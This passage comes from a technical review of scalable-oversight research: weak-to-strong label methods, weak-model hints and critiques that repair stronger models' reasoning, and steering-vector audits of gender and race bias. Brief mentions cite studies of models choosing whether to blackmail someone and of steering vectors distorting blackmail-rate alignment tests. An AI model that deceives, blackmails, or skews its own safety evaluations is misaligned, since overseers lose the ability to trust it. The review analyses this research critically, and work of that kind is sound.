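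A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports more encouraging results on transfer, though again on problems with a ready score. Agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception. For all ten, the methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for. Anthropic reports that the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the human researchers could not revise their submissions after seeing results.

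### Using weak labels only where the strong model needs them

When a strong model already knows the answer to a question, training it on a weak label can't improve that answer and may make it worse. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore train the strong model to predict whether it knows the answer. They give it questions from ARC, a science benchmark, mark its answers against the ground truth, and train a classifier on the results.

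On a new task, the strong model trains on its own answer wherever the classifier gives it at least an 80% chance of being right. For the other questions, the method adjusts the weak label slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels on similar questions

The average includes the strong model's own answers to questions it probably knows. If the weak label is 0.4 and the average is 0.9, the new label is 0.45.

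Lang and colleagues tested this with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a strong model of 14 billion. Its PGR was the highest of the methods they compared on all three tasks:

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA (common-sense reading questions) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

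The classifier accounted for more of the gain than the smoothing did. Without the classifier, the PGR on CosmosQA fell back to 0.21. Training the classifier without using it to choose labels gave 0.30, so the extra training on ARC does not explain the whole improvement.

The method depends on the classifier working on unfamiliar tasks. One way to measure this is the chance that the classifier ranks a question the model knows above one it doesn't, where guessing gives 50%. After training on ARC, the figure was 89% on SciQ and about 79% on the other two tasks in the table. On GSM8K, which consists of school maths word problems, it was 48%. An overseer relying on the classifier there would pick questions at random, and the strong model would train on many of its own mistakes.

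### Reading the supervisor's activations

*Trust Functions* uses a small network to predict whether each of the weak supervisor's answers is correct, based on the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of the answer. The researchers train this network on the supervisor's answers to questions from a dataset with known answers. They then apply it to the supervisor's answers on a new dataset, keep the highest-scoring ones as labels, and fine-tune the strong model on those. When the network was trained on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 98% of the labels kept from other multiple-choice datasets were correct. A human supervisor has no activations to record, so the method would need another signal before people could use it on their own labels.

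The results use a different measure from PGR:

recovery = (score after training − score before training) / (score after ground-truth training − score before training)

The two measures differ widely when the untrained strong model is already much better than its supervisor. In one pairing, the supervisor scored 43.1% on the multiple-choice questions and the untrained strong model 73.8%. Training raised the strong model to 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with filtered ones and 81.2% with the ground truth. The recovery was 12% for the random labels and 96% for the filtered ones. The PGR would have been 0.81 before any training and 0.83 after training on the random labels, a high score even though those labels were nearly useless.

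On competition maths, the supervisor solved only about 4% of the test problems. Filtered labels raised a four-billion-parameter model from 10.9% to 22.0%, close to the 22.9% it reached with the ground truth. Unfiltered labels raised it to 19.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the filter.

The strangest result came from chess puzzles, where a model with 14 billion parameters solved 44.1% of the test set after training on filtered labels from a supervisor that solved 6.9%. The model solved only 39.9% after training on the same number of correct solutions. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the model solved 43.6%, so the advantage came mostly from which puzzles passed the filter. Those puzzles were easier than average, but training on random puzzles of the same difficulty did not help the larger models.

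When each trained model labelled puzzles for the next larger one, the last model in the chain reached 48.2%. The filter worked less well with another model family, where a 13-billion-parameter model scored 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with ground-truth labels.

All of this requires ground truth from a similar task. For chess, it came from the same collection of puzzles, and the filter works less well when the format of the answers changes. A small set of correct labels from the new task itself would also allow an overseer to bound the share of wrong labels:

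true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of checked labels that pass the filter, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If 4% of 1,000 such labels are wrong and δ is 0.05, the true error rate is at most about 8%. The bound assumes that the checked labels are representative and that the overseer set the filter's threshold in advance. It applies only to the labels, not to what a strong model learns from them.

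### Accurate labels and useful labels

Keeping only the labels most likely to be correct can still leave in the most harmful errors. In the linear models that Li and Cai study, the strong model learns only the errors it can represent, so a more accurate supervisor may be less useful if more of its errors are ones the strong model can represent.

This matters when an overseer has several supervisors and must decide how much weight to give each. Li and Cai prove that choosing weights to minimize the supervisors' combined error can leave the strong model with more avoidable error than the best weights would, with no upper limit on the ratio. In simulations, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the strong model was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they followed a pattern. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors behave like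 this.

Unlabelled data also cannot determine the weights. In one of their examples, the best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of either 5/8 or 3/8, and only correct labels can show which. The number of correct labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not the size of the strong model's representation.

The theory also points to a risk in the agents' overlap-density method. It favors labels that are easy to predict from the strong model's representation, which would include the mistakes that the strong model copies most easily. The method's PGR of 0.75 suggests that such mistakes were not a serious problem on that dataset, but they could be if the supervisor's mistakes were more systematic.

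### An error that more weak labels cannot remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that under some assumptions, training on weak labels never reaches the right answer, however many labels there are. They treat a strong model as a mixture of "concepts", or ways of answering, such as personas. Aligning the model changes how often it uses each concept but not what it does within one. They assume that the weak supervisor has learned the desired mixture, but that its labels have biases the strong model cannot anticipate. They also assume that nobody has correct answers for the target task and that the questions themselves do not change.

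For tasks with numerical answers, they model weak-label training as a compromise between the strong model's original behaviour and the weak labels. With unlimited data, the strong model approaches

learned answer = η × original answer + (1 − η) × weak supervisor's average answer

where η, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the original behaviour. Suppose the right answer is 10, the original model would say 4, and the supervisor says 8 on average. Every possible compromise lies between 4 and 8. More data makes the model more certain of a wrong answer, unless the two errors happen to lie on opposite sides of the truth and cancel.

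Label refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the supervisor's answers and writes new labels itself, has a similar problem. If the strong model infers the intended persona 90% of the time, 10% of the new labels will come from the wrong personas, even with unlimited questions.

A third procedure does converge in this framework. It separates the strong model's outputs into concepts, uses the weak labels only to identify the right concept, and trains on the strong model's outputs for that concept, so the supervisor's mistakes don't enter the training data. This requires concepts that are distinct enough to separate and match, and Somerstep and colleagues say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. A simple version worked when they taught GPT-4o-mini a persona. Training on weak labels made the model's answers less accurate, while refinement kept them accurate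 but only partly transferred the persona. The separation procedure transferred the persona without the loss of accuracy.

A high PGR does not contradict this result, because the remaining error may be small. *Trust Functions* and the selective method also use ground truth from related tasks, which the framework leaves out. The chess experiments use correct answers from the target task itself, which the framework rules out. Where the selective method's classifier predicts that the strong model doesn't know the answer, the weak label still makes up 90% of the new label, so most of the supervisor's bias remains.

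The agents' best-described method comes closer to the procedure that converges. It uses the weak labels mainly to choose a direction it has already found in the strong model, then improves the model's consistency without labels. This could avoid the supervisor's bias if the most consistent direction is also the one people want. On the chat data, the researchers could confirm that it was because they had the ground truth.

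## A weak model's short hints that repair a stronger model's reasoning

In Woodpecker Distillation, the weak model writes a few words into the middle of the strong model's solution, and the strong model learns from how those words change its own predictions. The method doesn't use the weak model's answers, whereas the methods described so far all treat them as evidence of what is correct. Wang and colleagues distinguish their method from weak-label supervision and claim that the hints diagnose "reasoning bugs" in the strong model.

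The strong model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and the weak one is Gemma-3-4B-IT. On five sets of maths problems, 1,763 in all, the strong model solves 53.4% and the weak one 36.8%. The gap is widest on AIME 2024, where the strong model solves 16 of the 30 competition problems and the weak one 2. Because the two models are about the same size, the experiment gives little evidence of how hints would work if the strong model were far larger.

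### What counts as a reasoning bug

Wang and colleagues define a reasoning bug as a failure that a short hint partway through the solution can repair. This definition is operational because researchers can identify a bug by testing whether a hint repairs it, without finding the step that went wrong.

The first experiment used the 822 problems that the strong model got wrong under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers cut off each failed solution partway through and compared continuations with and without a hint from the weak model, allowing the same number of attempts for each. They measured Pass@16, the share of problems on which at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

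Pass@16 was 24.21% (199 problems) without hints and 26.16% (215 problems) with them. Most of the 16 extra problems came from Omni-Hard, a set of very difficult olympiad questions. The gain on AIME 2025 was larger in percentage points, from 57.14% to 61.90%, but it came from a single problem, as the model solved 13 instead of 12 of the 21 it had previously failed.

So the strong model could fix 199 of its failures just by trying again from the same point. Retrying may account for nearly all the failures that hints seemed to repair, and the hints' contribution is closer to 16 problems than to 215. The researchers don't report repeating this comparison, and two batches of 16 random attempts would differ somewhat even if the hints had no effect.

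### Sorting the hints

To turn hints into training data, the researchers take the strong model's greedy solution to a training problem and cut it after 100, 200 or 400 tokens. At each cut, the weak model reads the problem and the solution so far and writes 16 hints, which the researchers trim to at most 16 tokens each. The strong model then continues from each hint, with an instruction to use the hint only if it is mathematically helpful. A program checks the final answers. Hints that led to a correct answer go into the helpful set and the rest into the harmful set, although some of the "harmful" ones may only have failed to help. If all 16 hints at a cut succeed, or all 16 fail, the researchers discard that cut because it has no contrast between helpful and harmful hints.

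Luck can affect this sorting because, as Wang and colleagues describe the test, each hint gets only one continuation. If the hints had no effect and the strong model solved a problem half the time from token 200, about eight of the 16 continuations would still succeed, and the method would classify their hints as helpful. Problems like this are common in the training set. The researchers chose 2,956 of its 3,756 problems because the strong model had solved them in some but not all of eight attempts.

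### The training target

Wang and colleagues state that their method works better than training the strong model to write the helpful hints itself or to reproduce the repaired solutions, though they give no scores for either alternative. They say this is because the useful information is in how a hint changes the strong model's later predictions, not in the hint's wording.

They measure that change with a frozen copy of the strong model. The copy reads the problem, the solution up to the cut, and one hint. It then reads the next stretch of the *original* solution, one token at a time, and at each position gives a probability for every possible next token. Using the original solution for every hint means that the researchers compare predictions at the same place in the same text. They average the predictions over the helpful hints to get *p*₊ and over the harmful hints to get *p*₋. The copy's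 prediction with no hint is *p*₀. The training target for a token *v* is then

*q*(*v*) ∝ *p*₀(*v*) · exp(η · clip(log *p*₊(*v*) − log *p*₋(*v*)))

The sign ∝ means the values must still be scaled to add up to 1. The target starts from the strong model's original prediction, then gives more weight to tokens that are more probable after helpful hints than after harmful ones, and less weight to tokens that are less probable. η sets the strength of this correction, and the researchers use η = 2.

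Suppose there are only two possible tokens, perhaps "even" and "odd". The strong model's original prediction is *p*₀ = (0.2, 0.8), so it would probably write "odd". After helpful hints the average prediction is *p*₊ = (0.4, 0.6), and after harmful ones it is *p*₋ = (0.1, 0.9). With η = 2, the exponential is just the square of the ratio *p*₊/*p*₋:

"even": 0.2 × (0.4 / 0.1)² = 0.2 × 16 = 3.2

"odd": 0.8 × (0.6 / 0.9)² ≈ 0.8 × 0.444 ≈ 0.356

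Dividing each by their sum, 3.556, gives *q* = (0.9, 0.1). The strong model now trains towards writing "even" 90% of the time, though the helpful hints themselves raised it only to 40%. The method exaggerates any difference between the two sets of hints, including accidental ones.

Two safeguards limit this. The clip keeps the difference of logarithms between −4 and 4, but this is a loose limit, since with η = 2 it still lets a token's probability be multiplied by almost 3,000 before scaling. The second safeguard is a gate, a weight between 0 and 1 for each position:

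weight = JS(*p*₊, *p*₋) / 0.002, up to a maximum of 1

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. In the example it is about 0.063, so the position gets full weight. If the two averages had been (0.21, 0.79) and (0.20, 0.80), the divergence would be about 0.00008 and the weight about 4%. Most positions where the hints made no difference therefore drop out of training.

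The gate also reduces the damage from lucky hints. If the hints have no effect, the two averages should be similar, so the position should get little weight. But when one set contains only one or two hints, the averages can differ widely by chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the gate as a heuristic.

Finally, the trainable copy of the strong model learns to predict *q* from the problem and its original solution, without the weak model's hint. After training, it works without hints.

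### How many more problems the trained model solves

Average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. The main comparison is with self-training, in which the strong model trains on those of its own solutions that reach the right answer. Converting the percentages into problems makes the differences easier to judge:

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved, of 1,763 | AIME 2024, of 30 | AIME 2025, of 30 |
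|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 941 | 16 | 9 |
| Self-training | 53.8% | about 950 | 15 | 12 |
| Woodpecker Distillation | 54.8% | 966 | 19 | 13 |
| Same, with hints from the strong model itself | 53.4% | 942 | 17 | 13 |
| Same, without the gate | 53.0% | 935 | 17 | 11 |
| Same, without harmful hints | 22.1% | 390 | 1 | 2 |

The most impressive gains, 10 and 13.3 points on the two AIME sets, amount to three and four more problems solved. Scores on such small sets are unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on sets of 30 or 40 problems. Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness, but one AIME problem is still worth 3.3 points.

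The total is more stable. Wang and colleagues repeated the training twice, once with a different random seed and once with hints from another weak model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The three trained models solved 966, 965 and 963 problems, so the differences between training runs are small compared with the gain of 22 to 25 problems over the original model. Training gained little or nothing on MATH-500, the easiest set, where the original model solved 428 of 500 problems and the three trained models solved 432, 428 and 427.

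All three runs use the same problems and the same baseline, so the trained models could be ahead because this selection of problems happens to favour them. How likely that is depends on how many problems the original and trained models disagree about, which the researchers do not report. Chance alone would produce a gap this large a little under 10% of the time if the models disagreed on about 200 problems, and only 1–2% of the time if they disagreed on about 100. The improvement over the original model is probably real but small. The lead of about 15 problems over self-training, which the researchers ran only once, is less certain.

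The run without harmful hints did far worse than the original model, and even worse than the weak model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training target in this run amplifies quirks of the hints. Any inserted hint changes the next few predictions in ways unrelated to solving the problem, for example by making the model respond to an interruption. Helpful and harmful hints share these effects, so the effects largely cancel in the ratio *p*₊/*p*₋. Without the harmful hints, these effects stay in the target and the model trains on them.

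When the strong model wrote its own hints, the method solved one more problem. The researchers conclude that the weak model provides a useful variety of hints that the strong model doesn't produce on its own. The result supports using a different model, but it doesn't show that the other model has to be weaker.

### Whether a successful hint finds the error

A diagnosis should identify what is wrong, or at least where. Woodpecker Distillation inserts its hints at tokens 100, 200 and 400 of every solution, regardless of where the mistake is. Two other papers define the cause of a failure more strictly. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement can lead to a correct answer when everything before it is left unchanged. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run at a time, reruns what follows, and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement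 turns failure into success. A lucky rerun can mislead this test too, but both definitions require comparing steps, which Woodpecker Distillation never does.

The fixed positions probably come before most of the errors. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first mistake in failed solutions to difficult problems, and more than 60% of these mistakes came after the fiftieth step. The fiftieth step would fall within the first 400 tokens only if steps averaged eight tokens or fewer, and a line of algebra usually takes more. Many of Wang and colleagues' problems are easier than these, so their errors may come sooner. Still, a hint at token 100 often can't be correcting a mistake, because the strong model hasn't made one yet. More likely, the hint leads the model to a different line of reasoning that happens to avoid the mistake.

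Yang and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know where the error is. They used the same strong model as Wang and colleagues, on 334 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, identified its first wrong step, and wrote a replacement for that step. They then sampled 32 continuations for each problem:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once, of 334 |
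|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 31 |
| After the original wrong step | 29 |
| After a corrected step, written without the reference solution | 47 |
| After a corrected step, written with the reference solution | 80 |
| After a corrected step from a larger model with the reference solution | 101 |

Replacing the wrong step raised the number of problems solved from 29 to 80, but the overseer was either the strong model itself, given a worked solution, or a larger model from the same family, rather than a weaker model. Without the worked solution, the corrections solved only seven more problems than starting over. Finding an error in a solution to a problem one can't solve seems to be nearly as hard as solving the problem, which suggests that a weak model's hints would seldom work by locating the error.

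A hint can also repair an answer without containing any information about the problem. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) tested four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters that rated their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions, located the first error in each failed attempt. Theron cut the attempt off at that point, set the confidence ratings to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The 10% rating didn't indicate what was wrong, but it raised the share of corrected answers in all four models, from 10.6% to 20.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.0% to 24.5% for Phi-4.

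The same rating did harm after correct steps. Llama went on to the right answer 81.8% of the time with the high rating and 68.8% with the low one. From the gain on wrong steps and the loss on correct ones, Theron calculates how often an overseer has to be right about an error before such warnings do more good than harm:

required precision = loss on correct steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

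For Llama this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. The models' own ratings would not help find the errors, because they averaged at least 95% at the steps where the models went wrong. Woodpecker Distillation doesn't need to know in advance which steps are wrong, because it checks the final answer after every hint. This means its hints could work the same way as Theron's ratings, by prompting the strong model to reconsider.

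Even irrelevant text can have this effect. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted seven kinds of text into correct solutions by nine reasoning models, including false facts, a step written by another model and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models usually recovered, but insertions near the beginning did more damage. Some insertions led the models to express doubt, with words such as "wait", which helped them recover. Irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues compare hints with no hints but not with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the 16 extra repairs may come from the interruption itself.

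A hint that fails is also hard to interpret. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied models deciding whether to blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing, and tested inserted sentences meant to change the decision, such as a doubt or an ethical objection. Sentences taken from other models or written by hand had small and unstable effects. Sentences resampled from the model itself until one expressed the intended meaning had much larger effects. A weak model's hint may similarly fail because its wording is unlike the strong model's own, even if the advice is good. If all 16 hints fail, the strong model may still have a bug that a better-worded hint would repair.

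Wang and colleagues train on a score for each token that they call "associational" because it measures which tokens become more likely after successful hints, without establishing that writing those tokens makes the answer correct. The evidence supports the claim that, in some failed solutions, a few words from a less accurate model are enough to redirect the strong model to a right answer. The method doesn't identify the mistake, and because it changes only the text, it doesn't show which activations or weights produced the mistake.

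### Critiques instead of hints

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a weak model also redirects a stronger one, but only after the strong model has given a complete answer. The weak model writes a critique, and the strong model revises the answer. The critique only has to suggest a direction for the revision, for instance by noting that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking.

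The size gaps are also larger. On science questions and instruction-following, a model with 3.8 billion parameters critiques one with 14 billion. On AIME problems, a model with 1.7 billion critiques one with 8 billion. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critique |
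|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The gain on IFEval is large, but on AIME it is two problems out of 60 in both comparisons. The 16-attempt scores on GPQA are hard to interpret because the questions have four answer options, so random guessing would get at least one of 16 attempts right 99% of the time. A critique could raise this score without improving the strong model's judgement, just by making it change its answer more often. The gain with a single attempt was only 1.5 points.

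When the strong model receives a critique, it also gets a second look at its answer, which it does not get in the comparison runs. One control suggests that this second look matters. For each question, the researchers found a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused it for all 16 of the strong model's initial answers. With these "worst" critiques, the strong model still scored 88.0% on IFEval, about ten points higher than with no critique. With the "best" critiques, which had turned a wrong answer into a correct one, it scored 90.9%. Most of the improvement on IFEval came with revision of any kind, and better critiques added a few points. Critique quality mattered more on GPQA, where the model scored 92.4% with the best critiques and 83.3% with the worst, the latter slightly below its score with no critique.

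Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, found something similar with advice written in advance. They collected wrong answers from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, had GPT-4o-mini write critiques of them, and put a few of the critiques into the prompt of a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average score on five maths benchmarks was 59.2%, compared with 56.3% with five ordinary worked examples in the prompt. These critiques were chosen to cover the small models' most common kinds of mistake, regardless of the question. Choosing critiques to suit each question gave 58.7%, so general warnings worked at least as well as specific ones.

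### Training on critiques

To make the improvement permanent, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* trains the strong model on a filtered set of critiques. A critique is kept if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. Checking the revised answer requires known correct answers, so the weak model does not supervise the training by itself. A critique of an answer that was already correct can also meet the first condition, if the revised answer is still correct.

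As in Woodpecker Distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the strong model. After each round of training, the strong model writes new answers and the weak model critiques them. On IFEval, average accuracy over eight attempts rose from 61.6% to a best score of 68.7%, and it was still at that level when training ended. On GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, the researchers trained on 129 questions and tested on 121 others. Average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a best of 42.7% partway through training, but fell to 39.3% by the last epoch (one pass through the training questions), leaving a gain of about one point. The headline result comes from the epoch that scored best on the test questions, which an overseer without the answers could not have identified.

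This training uses only helpful critiques and does not collapse, whereas Woodpecker Distillation fell to 22.1% without harmful hints. The different training targets may explain this. The critique method trains the strong model only to match what it would predict after reading the critique. Woodpecker Distillation exaggerates the effect of its hints, so it depends more on the harmful hints to cancel irrelevant effects.

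Both methods are forms of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters what that information contains. The frozen copy received the full solution to each maths problem, only its final answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem. Averaged over five models, training on the first 256 tokens of each response raised accuracy by 0.9 points with the full solution, but lowered it by 0.7 points with an unrelated solution and by 3.7 points with only the final answer. Training on 1,024 tokens lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with either the full or the unrelated solution.

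In a separate test on problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of these models, improved from 34.0% to 39.9% when its frozen copy had the correct answers and to 42.2% when the copy had wrong ones. Another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in both cases. Self-distillation can therefore raise or lower a model's score for reasons that have little to do with whether the extra information is right.

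Woodpecker Distillation is partly protected against this because its target compares helpful and harmful hints, which largely cancels any effect they share. The critique method makes no such comparison, so its gains could come partly from practice at responding to criticism in general. A training run with critiques shuffled between questions would show how much their content contributes.

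## Steering a concept inside a model to measure hidden bias

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) measure whether a model's decisions depend on gender or race by changing its activations, whereas hints and critiques change only the text it reads. Suppose a bank uses a language model to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In the usual black-box audit, the auditor submits each application twice, once with "female" and once with "male" in the gender field, and compares the ratings. A model could pass by ignoring that field, yet still treat applicants differently when something else, such as a first name, indicates their gender. Cyberey and colleagues therefore leave gender out of the application and use steering to raise or lower a gender signal inside the model.

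### Building the gender vector

Instead of simply subtracting one average from another, the audit uses a refinement from an earlier paper by the same team, *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025). It starts from sentences, written by ChatGPT, that describe people in stereotypically feminine or masculine terms. The researchers ask the model which gender each sentence describes and turn its answer into a disparity score:

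*s* = P(female) − P(male)

A sentence with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. Sentences that score between −0.05 and 0.05 count as neutral. The method then averages the activations *a* for the feminine sentences, measured from the neutral average and weighted so that strongly gendered sentences count for more:

feminine average = Σ *s* × (*a* − neutral average) / Σ *s*

It computes a masculine average in the same way, scales both averages to length 1, and subtracts the masculine average from the feminine one. The researchers repeat this at every layer and keep the layer whose difference vector best separates feminine from masculine sentences in a second set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier paper used layer 25 of 32.

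During the audit, the researchers change the activations at that layer, at every word position:

*a*′ = *a* − *ρv̂* + *λv*

Here *v̂* is the gender vector scaled to length 1, and *ρ* is the amount of gender signal already in the activations. Subtracting *ρv̂* makes the application neutral. The researchers then add a chosen amount of signal, from *λ* = −1 (masculine) to *λ* = 1 (feminine). The vector *v* is *v̂* rescaled so that this range roughly matches the range of gender signal the model shows on the ChatGPT sentences.

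### The sensitivity score

The score is the rate at which the model's output changes as the gender signal increases:

*S* = lim (*λ* → 0) [*f*(*a* + *λv*) − *f*(*a*)] / *λ* = ∇*f*(*a*) · *v*

where *f* stands for the remaining layers, which turn the activations into a probability of "bad credit". In practice, the researchers run each application at 11 values of *λ* and fit a straight line to the results. The slope is the score. If the average probability of "bad credit" falls steadily from 45% at *λ* = −1 to 35% at *λ* = 1, the score is −5 percentage points.

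An auditor would fail a model if its score were further from zero than a chosen threshold. Cyberey and colleagues do not set a threshold, so they measure the model's bias without deciding whether it passes.

The steering scores are not quite on the same scale as the black-box scores, which measure the whole difference between "female" and "male". The steering scores cover only the distance from neutral to feminine, and their size also depends on how strongly gendered the ChatGPT sentences are. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling may not suit the inputs in a real audit.

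### Credit, court, admissions and medical decisions

The researchers tested three general models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B) and three specialized models for law, finance and medicine. They tested credit scoring on 1,000 real German loan applications. The table shows the gender effect on the probability of "bad credit", in percentage points. A negative number means the model favours women.

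| Model | "Female" or "male" in the text | Steering | Strongly gendered first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 (finance) | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case of bias that the gender field did not reveal. For Fin-Llama3, the two methods disagree even about which gender the model favours. For Qwen2.5-7B, steering found nothing extra. (Another table in the paper gives −1.8 for its text result.)

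First names provide a check that involves no steering. The researchers removed the gender field and inserted names from US birth records, chosen by the share of babies with that name who were girls. With names at the two extremes, the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Fin-Llama3 moved towards their steering scores. This is good evidence that both models respond to gender in ways the gender field does not show. The size of the effect is less certain, because it shrank from −4.3 to −1.3 for Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers added names that were at least 90% female or male.

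The names also show that a better black-box test would have found much of this bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for hiring. Models that had looked fair in simpler tests showed race and gender gaps of up to 12% when the tests included realistic details about the company and its hiring constraints.

In the court task, the model reads something a defendant said and decides whether to convict. One black-box test compares the model's decisions when the same statement is written in the African American Language dialect and in mainstream white English. A second states the defendant's race. For steering, the researchers built one race vector from texts in the two dialects and another from texts in which people wrote about their own or another racial identity. Positive numbers mean more convictions for black defendants,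 again in percentage points.

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul-7B (law) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasize that the two steering vectors always agree on the direction of the bias, while the two black-box tests can give very different results. But the bias found by steering runs opposite to the one the models show when the text states the defendant's race. An auditor who relied on steering would have warned of harsher treatment of black defendants and missed a large effect in the other direction. Agreement between the two vectors doesn't show which of these effects would matter in a real court. The largest steering result, for Saul-7B,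 is also the least stable. It fell from 19.7 to 4.6 with the second vector, probably because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

On university admissions and medical exam questions, both methods found less bias, mostly under one point. The researchers included these tasks to show that steering does not find bias everywhere. But steering can miss an effect. When the application stated the applicant's race as well as a name, Qwen2.5-7B was 3.2 points more likely to admit black applicants, but steering with the two vectors showed differences of only 0.9 and 0.1 points.

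### Whether steering changes only gender

A gender vector might also alter how the model reads other parts of an application. To test for this, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much each of the other variables matters, with and without steering. They used the first-order Sobol' index:

index = variation in the output explained by one variable / total variation in the output

For Llama-3.1-8B, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any gender information, 0.34 with steering, and 0.37 with first names. Across the leading variables in the credit task, steering changed the index by at most 0.01, the gender field by up to 0.02, and names by up to 0.07. Steering therefore seems to preserve the relative importance of these variables, at least from neutral to feminine, the half of the range tested for this comparison.

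But this check cannot detect a change that affects all applicants equally. Suppose the gender vector also contained a push towards the word "Good" that was unrelated to gender, and this lowered every applicant's probability of "bad credit" by five points. The differences between applicants would not change, so the indices would not change either, but the audit would report a gender bias of five points.

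Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show that something like this can happen. They built vectors to make models judge behaviour as more socially expected, using questions where A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". When they reversed the letters, so that A meant "expected" and C "taboo", the vectors still pushed the models towards the old letters (an effect of 3.2, down from 4.6) and had almost no effect on the intended meaning (0.02). On another dataset, the vectors mostly followed the meaning. The credit audit is less prone to this problem because its vector comes from questions about gender, not from questions answered "Good" or "Bad". But Gao and colleagues' vectors followed the letters mainly in later layers, and the gender vectors also come from fairly late layers.

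Another useful control is to steer with a random vector of the same length, which Gao and colleagues did and Cyberey and colleagues did not. Random vectors can have sizeable effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one moved the measured outcome by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points, though the intended vector moved it much further. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, describes a more extreme case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether GLM-5 would resort to blackmail. A vector built from sentences about putting a book on a top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed for the test. Without such a control, it is hard to know how much of a five-point effect on credit ratings is specific to gender.

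### Activations outside their normal range

A more basic objection is that steering can put a model into a state that no real input would produce. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, the later layers must then process activations that did not occur in training. The change in output may therefore reveal little about how the model treats real applicants.

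*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Its activations consist of four numbers. One unit in the next layer adds the first two, subtracts the last two, and outputs zero unless the result is positive. The result is never positive for normal inputs, so the unit does not affect the network's decisions on them.

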